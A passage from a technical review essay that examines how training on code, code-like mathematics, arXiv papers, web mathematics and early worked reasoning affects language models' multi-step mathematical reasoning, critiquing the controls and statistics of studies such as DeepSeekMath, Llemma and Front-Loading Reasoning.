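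Lu and colleagues used this material to continue pretraining finished models. Llama 3 8B scored 21.4% on MATH and 54.8% on GSM8K before this training. Training on the basic collection raised the scores to 35.3% and 65.8%, and adding the paired steps and programs raised them to 38.4% and 69.9%. The extra gain is respectable given that the pairs made up only 14% of the final corpus, but no control model was trained on the same amount of additional ordinary mathematics. Lu and colleagues also found that pairing steps with code worked better than using either alone. This is the most direct evidence that explanations make programs more useful, although it comes from models that had already finished pretraining and from programs written specially for mathematics.

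Their results also show that general code did very little to help a 7-billion-parameter model solve school word problems. Llama 2 solved 11.8% of GSM8K, and Code Llama, which had been trained on a further half a trillion tokens of mostly ordinary programs, solved 14.6%. Three passes over the 19.2-billion-token mathematical corpus, or about 58 billion tokens, then raised Code Llama's score to 52.3%. On MATH the three scores are 3.2%, 6.7% and 28.8%. Most of the corpus was mathematical prose, so the comparison is stronger evidence about the effect of subject matter than about the effect of explained code.

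### Mathematics that looks like code

The Chinese team also tried to find out which mathematical texts are most useful. They replaced part of the mathematics domain with passages that a filter had picked out as highly structured, and kept the total amount of mathematics the same. They call these passages cognitive scaffolds. One example asks for all whole numbers *n* such that *n*² + *n* + 1 divides *n*⁵ + *n*² + 1. The solution names the divisor *d* and proceeds under numbered headings:

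- *n*³ − 1 = (*n* − 1)(*n*² + *n* + 1), so *n*³ leaves remainder 1 on division by *d*.
- *n*⁵ = *n*² × *n*³ therefore leaves the same remainder as *n*², and the whole expression leaves the same remainder as 2*n*² + 1.
- Subtracting 2*d* gives −2*n* − 1, so *d* must divide 2*n* + 1.

Since *d* grows much faster than 2*n* + 1, only a few small values remain to check, and the answers are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Each line depends on the one before it, and the text includes every intermediate result.

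With more of this material, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH, 30.05% on CollegeMath and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K and 2% on CMath. The researchers think that formal structure hinders a model on easy problems that it can solve in plain language. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

This supports the view that worked steps matter, but the way the team chose the texts weakens the evidence. They filtered the mathematics with a simple classifier trained on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, so the filter selected mathematics that resembles code. Its precision of 99.98% measures how well it recognises programs, not how well it recognises reasoning. Supporters of the code hypothesis could also cite the result as evidence, since the most useful mathematics turned out to be laid out like a program.

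The chosen texts also differed from the rest in several ways at once:

| Feature | Original mathematics | Chosen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average derivation steps | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Share of symbols | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Indentation ratio | 0.0006 | 0.54 |
| Text length | 531 | 2,821 |

The number of steps rose by less than a third, but the texts were more than five times as long. Longer texts might help by giving complete solutions instead of fragments, whether or not they are indented. The filter may also have favoured the team's own generated problems, because generated solutions tend to have a regular layout. To separate these explanations, the team would have had to add long mathematical texts without the code-like layout. They tried only one amount of replacement, and they say they don't claim that more is always better.

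Other researchers would find it hard to fill these gaps. The paper says that its code and data are in an anonymous repository but gives no address, and it doesn't report each domain's share of the corpus. The boundary between pure and mixed code is central to the study, and without the corpus nobody else can check how individual files were classified. RedPajama and SlimPajama are less cleanly sorted, but anyone can download them and sort them again.

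The researchers also recorded which experts handled mathematical, programming and general questions. Removing pure code considerably changed the routing of programming questions, while removing the structured mathematics changed routing much less. They took this as a sign that structured text improves reasoning without disturbing other abilities. The result fits their account, but a change in routing does not show how a model solves a problem.

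### Which features of code matter in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on example answers takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can test many variations. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They built two sets of 120,000 requests, one with programming requests answered in ten programming languages and the other with requests answered in ordinary prose. Training on code, or on an equal mixture of the two, gave the best result on 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks and 64% of the natural-language tasks. Two of the four options they compared contained code, so chance alone would give 50%, and the advantage on natural-language tasks is modest.

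They then altered the programs to see which features mattered. Some edits changed the form, for instance by removing all spaces and line breaks. Others changed the meaning of the words, for instance by renaming every variable to `var_1`, `var_2` and so on, or by replacing keywords such as `if` with nonsense. Edits to the form lowered scores more, especially on mathematics and code. But some of these edits rewrote the program as pseudocode or a flowchart, and those versions often worked as well as real code on tasks other than writing programs. Models therefore don't seem to need exact syntax, as long as the outline of the procedure remains visible.

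Two of the results count against the importance of explanations. Models trained on code with deliberately misleading comments, which referred to astrology or imaginary bugs, did about as well as those trained on the original. Models trained on a version that replaced the program with a numbered list of instructions in plain English generally did worst. However, those lists explained how to write the program ("Define a function named...") and, like the programs, did not show the intermediate results of an example with actual numbers, so they are a poor test of worked steps.

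Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Not All Code Is Equal* whether simple or complicated programs help more. They mainly measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. A program without branches has one path, and each `if` or loop adds another. They also counted lines of code. For each measure, they made five sets of 8,087 examples, from the simplest programs to the most complex, and a sixth set with all levels mixed. They did this once with different solutions to the same problems and once with different problems. They then fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on every set.

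Their main result is that training on one level of complexity beat the mixed set in 20 of 24 cases (83%). This is not strong evidence for careful selection, because chance alone predicts exactly the same number. Each comparison sets the best of five results against a single one. If complexity made no difference, the mixed set would come first of six in one-sixth of cases, and at least one of the other five would beat it in the remaining 20 of 24.

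The comparison of code with ordinary text is also uneven. Mistral 7B scored 5.0% on GSM8K after training on conversations and 60.0% after training on the simplest code solutions. A few thousand conversations are unlikely to erase a model's arithmetic, so the model probably stopped giving answers in a form that the grader could read. The two groups of models may also have answered different sets of questions. The code-trained models' GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be on a test of 200 questions, but most of the conversation-trained models' scores are not. Results also varied widely between models. On MATH, Qwen2.5 7B scored 46.8% after conversations and between 54.0% and 61.4% after code, while the 3B version did no better with code than without it.

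Comparing each tuned model with the same model before tuning avoids some of these problems. *How Code Helps Different Tasks?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for six models, using 1,706 verified Python problems that cover ten kinds of program. Average scores on question answering rose for all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Mathematics scores rose for four, in one case by only 0.1 points, and fell by 3.0 points for Gemma 2. Yu and colleagues also trained each model on one kind of program at a time. For Llama 3.1, training on everyday utility programs raised the score on medium-difficulty MATH problems by 7.6 points, while training on dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from stored partial results, lowered it by 2.9. For Llama 3.2, utility programs lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by the same amount. They report no significance tests,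 so some of these reversals may be noise.

These studies bear only indirectly on pretraining, partly because they are so small. Waheed and colleagues cut each example off at 2,048 tokens, so their 120,000 examples contain at most 246 million tokens, while large models pretrain on trillions. The models had also already been trained by their developers, and for all recent families that training included a great deal of code and mathematics. A few thousand programs may bring out an ability the model already has, or only teach it to set out its answers more clearly, and neither effect would show where the ability came from.

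None of the three studies tested code alone either. Every program in them answers a request written in English, and Twist and colleagues put a few sentences of prose around each solution. A model that trains on such pairs learns what each program is for, information that may be missing from a code file on GitHub.

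## Research papers compared with mathematics from the web

A web page that takes a student through an equation and a paper on the gas in galaxies both count as scientific text, but a model may learn very different things from them. Google trained Minerva on equal shares of papers and mathematical web pages, so its scores cannot show which of them helped. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested them separately in *DeepSeekMath*. They took a general model with 1.3 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on one mathematical corpus at a time, using 150 billion tokens in each run.

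### Four mathematical corpora

Two of the corpora were OpenWebMath, which consists of web pages, and Proof-Pile-2, which adds papers and code. A third, MathPile, is more than 85% arXiv papers. DeepSeek built the fourth from Common Crawl. It trained a classifier on 500,000 OpenWebMath pages and 500,000 other pages, then kept the pages that scored as most mathematical. The first round missed many mathematical pages because the training examples were not varied enough. DeepSeek then looked for sites where the classifier had already selected more than a tenth of the pages, such as the forum MathOverflow. It added more pages from those sites to the examples and trained the classifier again.

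DeepSeekMath collected mathematical web pages in four rounds and stopped because the third had already found nearly 98% of the material. This produced 35.5 million pages with 120 billion tokens, almost seven times as much web mathematics as Minerva had. DeepSeekMath also removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with GSM8K, MATH or other tests.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on each corpus. The number of passes is 150 billion divided by the corpus size.

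| Corpus | Billions of tokens | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, technical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 2.9 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| MathPile (mostly papers) | 8.9 | 16.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| OpenWebMath (web pages) | 13.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 29.6 |
| Proof-Pile-2 (papers, web pages, code) | 51.9 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek's corpus (web pages) | 120.2 | 1.2 | 23.8 | 13.6 | 33.1 |

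Every corpus with a large share of web pages raised the scores substantially, but MathPile, which is mostly papers, did not. MathPile is also the smallest corpus, so its model read the same text about 17 times. But OpenWebMath is only 50% larger, and 11 passes over it roughly quadrupled the GSM8K score. DeepSeek's corpus was already ahead of Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, before either model had reread much of its text, so its advantage does not come from size alone.

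The result for Proof-Pile-2 is more favorable to papers. Shao and colleagues drew papers, web pages and code from it in the ratio 2:4:1, or about 43, 86 and 21 billion tokens. The model trained on this mix beat the one trained on 150 billion tokens of OpenWebMath alone by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH. Papers and code together were therefore slightly more useful than the web pages they replaced. However, those web pages would have been the seventh to eleventh pass over the same text, and the gain may have come from the code rather than the papers.

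### Papers on their own

MathPile also contains textbooks, Wikipedia articles and forum pages, so Shao and colleagues repeated the test with the 28 billion tokens of arXiv papers in RedPajama. They also added a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which had already been trained on a great deal of code. They trained it on 40 billion tokens from each collection.

| Model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, technical subjects | CMath (Chinese) |
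|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 12.3 |
| 1.3 billion | MathPile | 2.7 | 3.3 | 15.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 billion | RedPajama's papers | 3.3 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 7 billion | None | 29.0 | 12.5 | 38.1 | 45.9 |
| 7 billion | MathPile | 23.6 | 11.5 | 35.8 | 37.9 |
| 7 billion | RedPajama's papers | 28.1 | 11.1 | 35.2 | 42.6 |

The larger model's results are more informative because it could already solve a fair number of problems, so its scores could rise or fall. They fell on all four tests. Repetition cannot explain the drop, at least for RedPajama's papers, since 40 billion tokens is only about 1.4 passes over them.

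The larger model also became worse at formal proofs, which is surprising because papers contain many proofs. In this test, a model receives a problem with an informal proof and writes a version that the proof-checking program Isabelle can verify, while an automated prover fills in the gaps. DeepSeek-Coder succeeded on 21.7% of the problems before the extra training, 16.4% after training on MathPile, and 11.9% after training on RedPajama's papers. A formal proof is a kind of program, so the model had probably lost some of its skill with code during this training.

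Other losses also look like forgetting. After training on MathPile, which is mainly in English, the small model could hardly answer Chinese questions. After training on RedPajama's papers, it scored 9.0% on the technical subjects of MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read. A model trained on nothing but papers for 150 billion tokens partly forgets how to answer questions, whatever else it learns. Still, the model trained only on OpenWebMath improved from 12.3% to 16.8% on CMath, a Chinese test, although that corpus is also largely English.

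Shao and colleagues conclude that arXiv papers "seem ineffective in improving mathematical reasoning", but they treat this conclusion as tentative because they had not tested papers in combination with other data, in larger models, or on tasks such as turning a formal proof into ordinary language. They also kept papers in the training data for their final model, DeepSeekMath, which started from DeepSeek-Coder and trained on another 500 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 56% came from the new web corpus, 20% from GitHub, 10% from arXiv, 10% from general web text and 4% from mathematical code.

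That training raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 29.0% to 64.2% on GSM8K and from 12.5% to 36.2% on MATH. The model then beat the largest Minerva model, which is 77 times its size and scored 58.8% and 33.6%. Minerva still scored higher on undergraduate science problems (17.6% against 15.4%) and on the technical subjects of MMLU (63.9% against 56.5%), where factual knowledge probably matters more.

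### What a finished paper leaves out

One likely reason for these results is the one that led Galactica's developers to add worked examples, namely that experts skip steps when they write for other experts. One of the hardest MATH problems defines *f*(*r*) as the sum of 1/*j*ʳ for every *j* from 2 to 2008 and asks for the total of *f*(2), *f*(3), *f*(4) and so on without end. A full solution goes through these steps:

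- Change the order of the two sums, so that each *j* has its own endless series 1/*j*² + 1/*j*³ + ...
- Add up that series, which gives 1/(*j*(*j* − 1)).
- Rewrite this as 1/(*j* − 1) − 1/*j*.
- Write out the terms from *j* = 2 to 2008 and cancel, which leaves 1 − 1/2008 = 2007/2008.

A research paper that needed this result would probably give it in one line and mention only that the sum telescopes. A model can learn from that line that such sums have short answers, but the line leaves out the intermediate results that the model would have to write down itself. A homework-help page is more likely to include all four steps.

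Papers also seldom use the question-and-answer format of GSM8K and MATH. A theorem comes with a proof but no final number to check. Papers use dense notation, and many define their own symbols, so what a model learns about a symbol in one paper may be wrong in the next.

*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct some of the process that finished papers leave out. The project cleaned arXiv papers from 2006 to January 2026, removed defective ones and duplicates, and rebuilt 1.8 million of them as records of how an author might have written the paper stage by stage. For later fine-tuning, it also took passages from a smaller set of the best papers and derived from each one a task and the deliberation that could have led to the passage. This work is useful only if finished papers lack something that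 models need.

### Code before mathematics

Shao and colleagues also tested whether training on code first helps a model learn mathematics. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of either code or general text, then on 150 billion tokens of web mathematics from an earlier version of their corpus. Both runs had the same length, so this is a fixed-budget test in two stages. They also trained one model on the mathematics alone and another on a mixture of code and mathematics. In the table, "with Python" means the model wrote a program and a computer ran it. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, most of which need several steps.

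| Further training (billions of tokens) | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 28.1 |
| 400 general text | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 27.7 |
| 400 code | 5.9 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 31.5 |
| 150 mathematics | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 32.5 |
| 400 general text, then 150 mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 32.7 |
| 400 code, then 150 mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 35.3 |
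| 400 code and 150 mathematics, mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 35.6 |

Starting with code instead of general text raised scores by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, or about 40 problems on each test. Chance could produce either gap, although scores on CMath also rose, by 2.5 points. Shao and colleagues take this as a partial answer to whether code improves reasoning, and they believe that it does, at least in mathematics. If so, the effect is small compared with that of mathematical text. The 400 billion tokens of code alone added 3.0 points on GSM8K, while 150 billion tokens of web mathematics added 17.6.

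Mixing the code with the mathematics lowered the scores. The mixed model was trained on the same 150 billion tokens of mathematics as the model trained on mathematics alone, plus all the code, and scored 2.9 points lower on GSM8K and 1.0 lower on MATH. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* left open whether code lowers mathematics scores only because it replaces mathematical text. That cannot explain the drop here. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model this small lacks the capacity to absorb both at once, and a larger model might not have the problem.

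Code helped most when the model could run programs. The mixed model solved 19.7% of GSM8K that way, against 11.4% for the model trained on mathematics alone. The code-first model lost much of its programming ability during the mathematics stage, with its HumanEval score falling from 25.0% to 12.2%. The mixed model scored 29.3%.

The results on BIG-Bench Hard are perhaps the most relevant to the wider question, because its tasks are not mainly mathematical. Code raised the score to 31.5%, while the same amount of general text left it at 27.7%. After both models had trained on mathematics, the code model still led by 2.6 points. These are single runs, and many of the tasks offer only a few possible answers, so scores around 30% may not be far above guessing. But this is one of the few fixed-budget comparisons in which code improved scores on a test made up largely of multi-step problems outside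 mathematics.

### Llemma and Minerva

Llemma, an open model from Princeton University, the research group EleutherAI and several partners, followed the same order on a larger scale. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) started from Code Llama and continued its pretraining on Proof-Pile-2, whereas Minerva had started from a general model. This further training covered 200 billion tokens for the smaller Llemma and 50 billion for the larger one.

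| Model | Parameters | Mathematical training (billions of tokens) | GSM8K | MATH | Undergraduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | none | 11.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | none | 10.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Llemma | 7 billion | 200 | 36.4 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 164 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| Code Llama | 34 billion | none | 29.6 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Llemma | 34 billion | 50 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 11.8 |
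| Minerva | 62 billion | 109 | 52.4 | 27.6 | 12.0 |

The small Llemma beat the small Minerva by 20 points on GSM8K and 4 on MATH. The larger Llemma came close to a Minerva almost twice its size that was trained on more than twice as much mathematical text. The table gives little reason to credit the code for these results. At 7 billion parameters, Code Llama was no better than Llama 2 on GSM8K, so any benefit of the code must have appeared only after training on mathematics. DeepSeek's controlled test found such an effect, but it was only about three points.

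The difference between the base models is a more likely explanation. PaLM with 8 billion parameters solved only 4.1% of GSM8K before it became Minerva, less than half of Code Llama's score. Llemma was also trained on more web mathematics than papers, while Minerva was trained on equal amounts of each. On MATH, mathematical training improved the two small models by almost the same amount, 13.5 points for Llemma and 12.6 for Minerva. Training a second Llemma from Llama 2 on the same data would separate the effect of the code from these other differences.

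The contribution of code is easier to see when the models can use Python. Code Llama with 7 billion parameters solved 10.5% of GSM8K problems in words and 27.1% by writing programs. A program must contain the right operations in the right order, but the computer works out the results, so the code model could plan a solution much more often than it could carry one out. That fits the idea that a model learns from programs how to divide up a problem but not how to write down intermediate values. Llemma's mathematical training narrowed the gap, with scores of 36.4% in words and 40.1% with Python.

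Azerbayev and colleagues also checked whether test problems had leaked into the training data, which is a greater risk with web pages than with papers. They searched the corpus for runs of 30 words or symbols from the test problems and found matches in OpenWebMath for 348 of the 5,000 MATH problems. In a sample of 100 matches, half of the pages gave a solution with the right answer. Llemma was not consistently better on problems with a match than on the others. At the highest level of difficulty, the larger model solved 6.1% of the problems with a match and 6.4% of those without one. Only two GSM8K problems had matches, so leaks cannot account for the gains on that test.

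To choose their mixture, the researchers briefly trained Code Llama on six different ratios of papers to web pages to code and measured its perplexity on the MATH training problems. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The 2:4:1 ratio gave the lowest perplexity, 1.478. Swapping the shares of papers and web pages, to 4:2:1, gave 1.487.

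Web pages thus came out ahead, but by well under one per cent. Every ratio included papers, so the test cannot show what would happen without them. It may also overrate the web pages, because the short runs repeated the data much less than the full run did. OpenWebMath has only 15 billion tokens, and at the chosen ratio the full run of the small model went through it about seven times and through the papers less than twice.

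### The case for papers

Nobody has shown that papers are useless, and they contain knowledge that other text lacks. Galactica did well in the subjects that papers cover, and GSM8K measures little of that knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues kept arXiv papers in Olmo 3 for a more modest reason, which is that the papers' LaTeX source also teaches a model to format mathematics correctly.

Papers may also matter more for harder problems. *ACADREASON* (2025) introduces a benchmark of academic research problems and measures how much hints help. GPT-5 passed 16% of the problems without hints. Background information left the pass rate at 16%, definitions raised it to 24%, a description of the method raised it to 34%, and all the hints together raised it to 40%. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss went from 4% to 22%. Research papers supply definitions and methods, and school exercises mostly do not. But these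 results support the argument only indirectly, because a hint chosen to fit the question is much more useful than a paper the model read once among trillions of other tokens.

Model size is the third reason. Shao and colleagues tested papers on models with up to 7 billion parameters, which may be too small to fill in the steps that an expert leaves out. The largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, gained a great deal on MATH, but nobody can tell how much the papers in its training data contributed.

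### Removing papers from a mixture

To test fairly whether papers help, researchers would replace only the papers in a good pretraining mixture with other text and measure how well the resulting model solves multi-step problems. Several projects since 2025 have come close to this test.

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small models at Meta on seven open datasets, including arXiv, and then left out one dataset at a time. They sampled equally from every dataset and repeated no data, so that larger datasets would not have an advantage. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, reduced performance the most in knowledge, code and mathematics. Program files helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath helped code. They plot the effect of leaving out arXiv but draw no conclusion from it in their discussion.

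Their design would not settle the matter anyway, because they measured how well the models predicted sample texts, not whether the models solved problems. They also took those samples from the training sources and classed arXiv papers as knowledge, so a model trained without papers would do worse on the knowledge samples partly because it had never seen such documents.

Olmo 3's mixture search gives a rough ranking of sources, because the number of passes indicates how often it paid to repeat each one:

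| Source | Available (billions of tokens) | Used in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34 | 152 | 4.5 |
| GitHub code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers in LaTeX | 21 | 51 | 2.4 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
| General web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |

By this measure, arXiv papers were more useful than ordinary web text but less useful than web mathematics, which agrees with Llemma's short runs. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the mixture largely because they are so numerous. The ranking's reliability depends on the search, which used tiny models and many tests outside mathematics.

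Ettinger and colleagues relied on papers much less in midtraining. Problems and solutions written by language models made up about 19% of that mixture, and academic PDFs made up 5%. The researchers kept the PDFs mainly so that the data would not change too abruptly.

Three other recent studies do not isolate the effect of research papers. *ZGCM-1* used a model with 0.3 billion parameters and about 30 billion tokens to search for a data mixture. It kept both academic PDFs and LaTeX papers, but reports no result for any single source. *olmOCR* (2025) compares two ways of extracting text from the same academic PDFs, with 50 billion tokens of midtraining for each, so it measures the effect of the extraction method, not of the papers. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 17.6% on MATH after 10 billion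 tokens of FineMath, a collection of educational web pages on mathematics, and 22.6% after 30 billion. Its GSM8K score rose from 46.9% to 50.2%. This is more evidence for web mathematics, but the mathematical experiments did not include papers for comparison.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) describes models trained on 100 billion tokens from an open corpus. Removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web text lowered it only to 41%. Because the first removal combined several kinds of material, the experiment cannot show whether the mathematics or the question-and-answer form mattered more.

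None of these projects provides a clean test of research papers, but a small experiment could. To screen candidate data for midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues train a model on 5 billion tokens of the new data plus 5 billion of web text, and compare it with the same model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Repeating this procedure with arXiv papers, adding a third arm for web mathematics, and testing on MATH and undergraduate problems would measure what papers add to a model already trained on a good general mixture.

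## Whether later training can supply what pretraining left out

If post-training can teach multi-step reasoning on its own, early pretraining could do without code and scientific text. Two earlier results suggest this is possible. The text-only model of Aryabumi and colleagues nearly matched the best one after a late training phase that included a little code, and the model that Ma and colleagues pretrained on code lost its lead on analogies after instruction tuning.

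Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, call post-training a primary driver of recent progress in reasoning models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strongest version of the opposite view, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. The two positions are closer than they sound, because post-training could produce most of the gain in scores and still depend on what the base model already knows.

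*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) offers some evidence that post-training mostly improves what models do while writing their steps, and adds little to how well they represent a problem beforehand. The study measured that representation with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, before the model wrote any steps. The probes were far more accurate than chance after pretraining. Their accuracy rose by less than 5% in nearly all stages of post-training, although the written answers became much more accurate. The probes cannot show which pretraining text the initial ability came from.

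### Worked reasoning early or late

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers replaced 20% of that corpus. One model got a varied set of 336 billion tokens, more than half of it mathematics, with answers averaging about 550 tokens. Another got 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and the last got both sets.

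All four models then had the same fine-tuning on the long examples, and the baseline and the combined-data model went on to reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these two. AIME, a harder American competition, had 30 problems in 2024.

| Stage | GSM8K, baseline | GSM8K, reasoning data early | MATH, baseline | MATH, reasoning data early | AIME 2024, baseline | AIME 2024, reasoning data early |
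|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 59.7 | 85.1 | 34.6 | 59.6 | – | – |
| After fine-tuning | 81.2 | 92.8 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 8.1 | 41.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 93.1 | 72.1 | 87.1 | 12.3 | 45.2 |

Early reasoning data left a large advantage that later training did not remove. On these tests the advantage mostly narrowed during post-training, although Akter and colleagues write that it widens at every stage. The lead on MATH fell from 25 points to 21 and then 15, and the lead on GSM8K fell from 25 to 12 and then 9. Part of the reason is that the better model was approaching the maximum score. On AIME, where both models were far below the maximum, the lead stayed at about 33 points. Fine-tuning also doubled the baseline's MATH score.

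The researchers then doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average over several groups of tests rose from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model with early reasoning data. (Elsewhere the paper reports 29.9% for the baseline after the original amount of long examples, so doubling may have added only about four points.) They conclude that fine-tuning cannot replace a good foundation, but the test is too small to show that. The original set had 4.8 million examples, or 48 billion tokens if each had 10,000 tokens. Even twice that is less than half of the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data used to pretrain the other models.

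The large, varied set helped more in pretraining, but the small set of long answers helped more in fine-tuning. In pretraining, the varied set raised GSM8K accuracy to 82.7%, while the long answers raised it only to 65.2%. Repetition is a likely cause of this gap, because the small set holds perhaps 12 billion tokens and the model would have read it about 17 times. Models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the long answers and 31.5% after fine-tuning on the varied set.

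The experiment provides little evidence about leaving out code or science, because the researchers varied the amount of worked reasoning while all four models trained on mathematics and code throughout. The result supports the view that worked steps matter and shows that including them early helps, but a model that had never seen code might catch up more easily, or not at all.

### Repeating a small collection from the start

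A developer with only a small collection of specialised text must decide whether to spread it through pretraining or save it for fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested both options with three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. For each collection, they pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which 0% to 5% came from the collection. At 5%, a model read the collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until its predictions of unseen text stopped improving, so that models that saw the collection only in fine-tuning were not limited by too few passes over it.

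| Collection | Lower prediction error from early mixing | Pretraining tokens saved | Gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The small reductions in error came with meaningful gains in the other two columns. On proofs, the small model with early data outperformed a model three times its size that was trained on proofs only in fine-tuning. Accuracy on a four-option version of MATH rose by up to 6 points.

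Baek and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it predicts new text worse. During fine-tuning, the model trains only on the collection, and its error on unseen text starts to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the collection is mixed with general text, which limits overfitting enough to allow dozens of passes. The model then needs less fine-tuning and forgets less of its general knowledge. Mixing 10% or 20% of general text into the fine-tuning data helped the late group but did not close the gap.

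Their formula gives the error on unseen text as the sum of the error on the training copies, which falls as a power of the number of pretraining tokens, and the gap between the errors on training and unseen text, which grows as a power of the same number. A larger share of specialised text speeds up both the fall and the growth. For music, 10% was best in runs under 30 billion tokens, 5% did better than 10% in longer runs, and 2% was best beyond 240 billion.

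Very small collections are an exception. With 30 million tokens of music, it was better to add the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, at 1% of the mix, or about seven passes through the collection. With 3 million tokens, even this schedule repeated the music too many times.

Early mixing also helped more when the rest of the corpus contained little similar data. In a translation test with a smaller model, the gain from including English–Japanese pairs early rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese text in the corpus fell from 10% to 0.1%. A web corpus already contains a fair amount of code and mathematics, so a developer who postpones the specialised collections probably loses less than the music experiments suggest.

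### Single facts and chains of facts

Worked reasoning uses up tokens that could have taught the model more facts. Huang and colleagues, whose mixture tests on family-like relationships and mathematics were described earlier, first studied this trade-off in an artificial world simple enough to analyse. It consists of states and of rules that move each state to another. For example, the states could be four rooms, A to D. The red rule moves a person one room along (A to B, and so on, with D leading back to A), and the blue rule moves them two along (A to C, B to D, and so on). Each fact consists of a room, a rule and the room that rule leads to, so this world has eight facts.

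The model reads a list of rules and a starting room, such as "red, blue, A". A single-fact example trains it only on the first move, to B, while a worked chain trains it on every move, to B and then to D. To test whether the model can use a fact it knows in a chain, the researchers leave some facts out of the training chains. If they leave out "blue from B leads to D", they remove the chain above from training and use it as a test question. The model is still trained on the fact by itself, so failing the question means that it cannot use the fact in a chain.

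Researchers trained a one-layer model on a world with 64 states and 8 rules. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. The best share of single facts was generally larger for longer chains, and it usually fell when the researchers withheld more facts. Two settings did not follow this second pattern, but in both, several shares did almost equally well.

For a simplified model they also proved where the optimum lies when the world is large. Let β be the weight on single facts and 1 − β the weight on chains. Let *L* be the length of the chains, *q* the fraction of facts withheld, and *z* = *L*(1 − *q*). To a first approximation, the model's progress on withheld facts is proportional to

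β × (1 − β) × (β + (1 − β)/*z*)

The model can learn a withheld fact only from single-fact examples, hence β. It can learn to use facts at later steps only from chains, hence 1 − β. It learns this use faster if it already knows the facts that occur in the chains, and the last factor measures how well it knows them. A chain divides its weight among *L* steps, so a longer chain teaches each fact more weakly and single-fact examples have to make up the difference. The product is largest at

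β = 1 / (2 − *z* + √(*z*² − *z* + 1))

With half the facts withheld, the best weight on single facts is 0.50 for chains of two steps, 0.58 for four and 0.62 for eight. It always lies between one third and two thirds. Withholding three quarters of the facts instead of half lowers the best weight for four steps to 0.50. In the test with relationships between named people, four-step questions also needed a larger share of single facts than questions with two or three steps.

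Pretraining on worked solutions doesn't remove the need for text that supplies facts, and harder reasoning may increase that need. This is a reason to include scientific text even if models learn to reason from worked steps.

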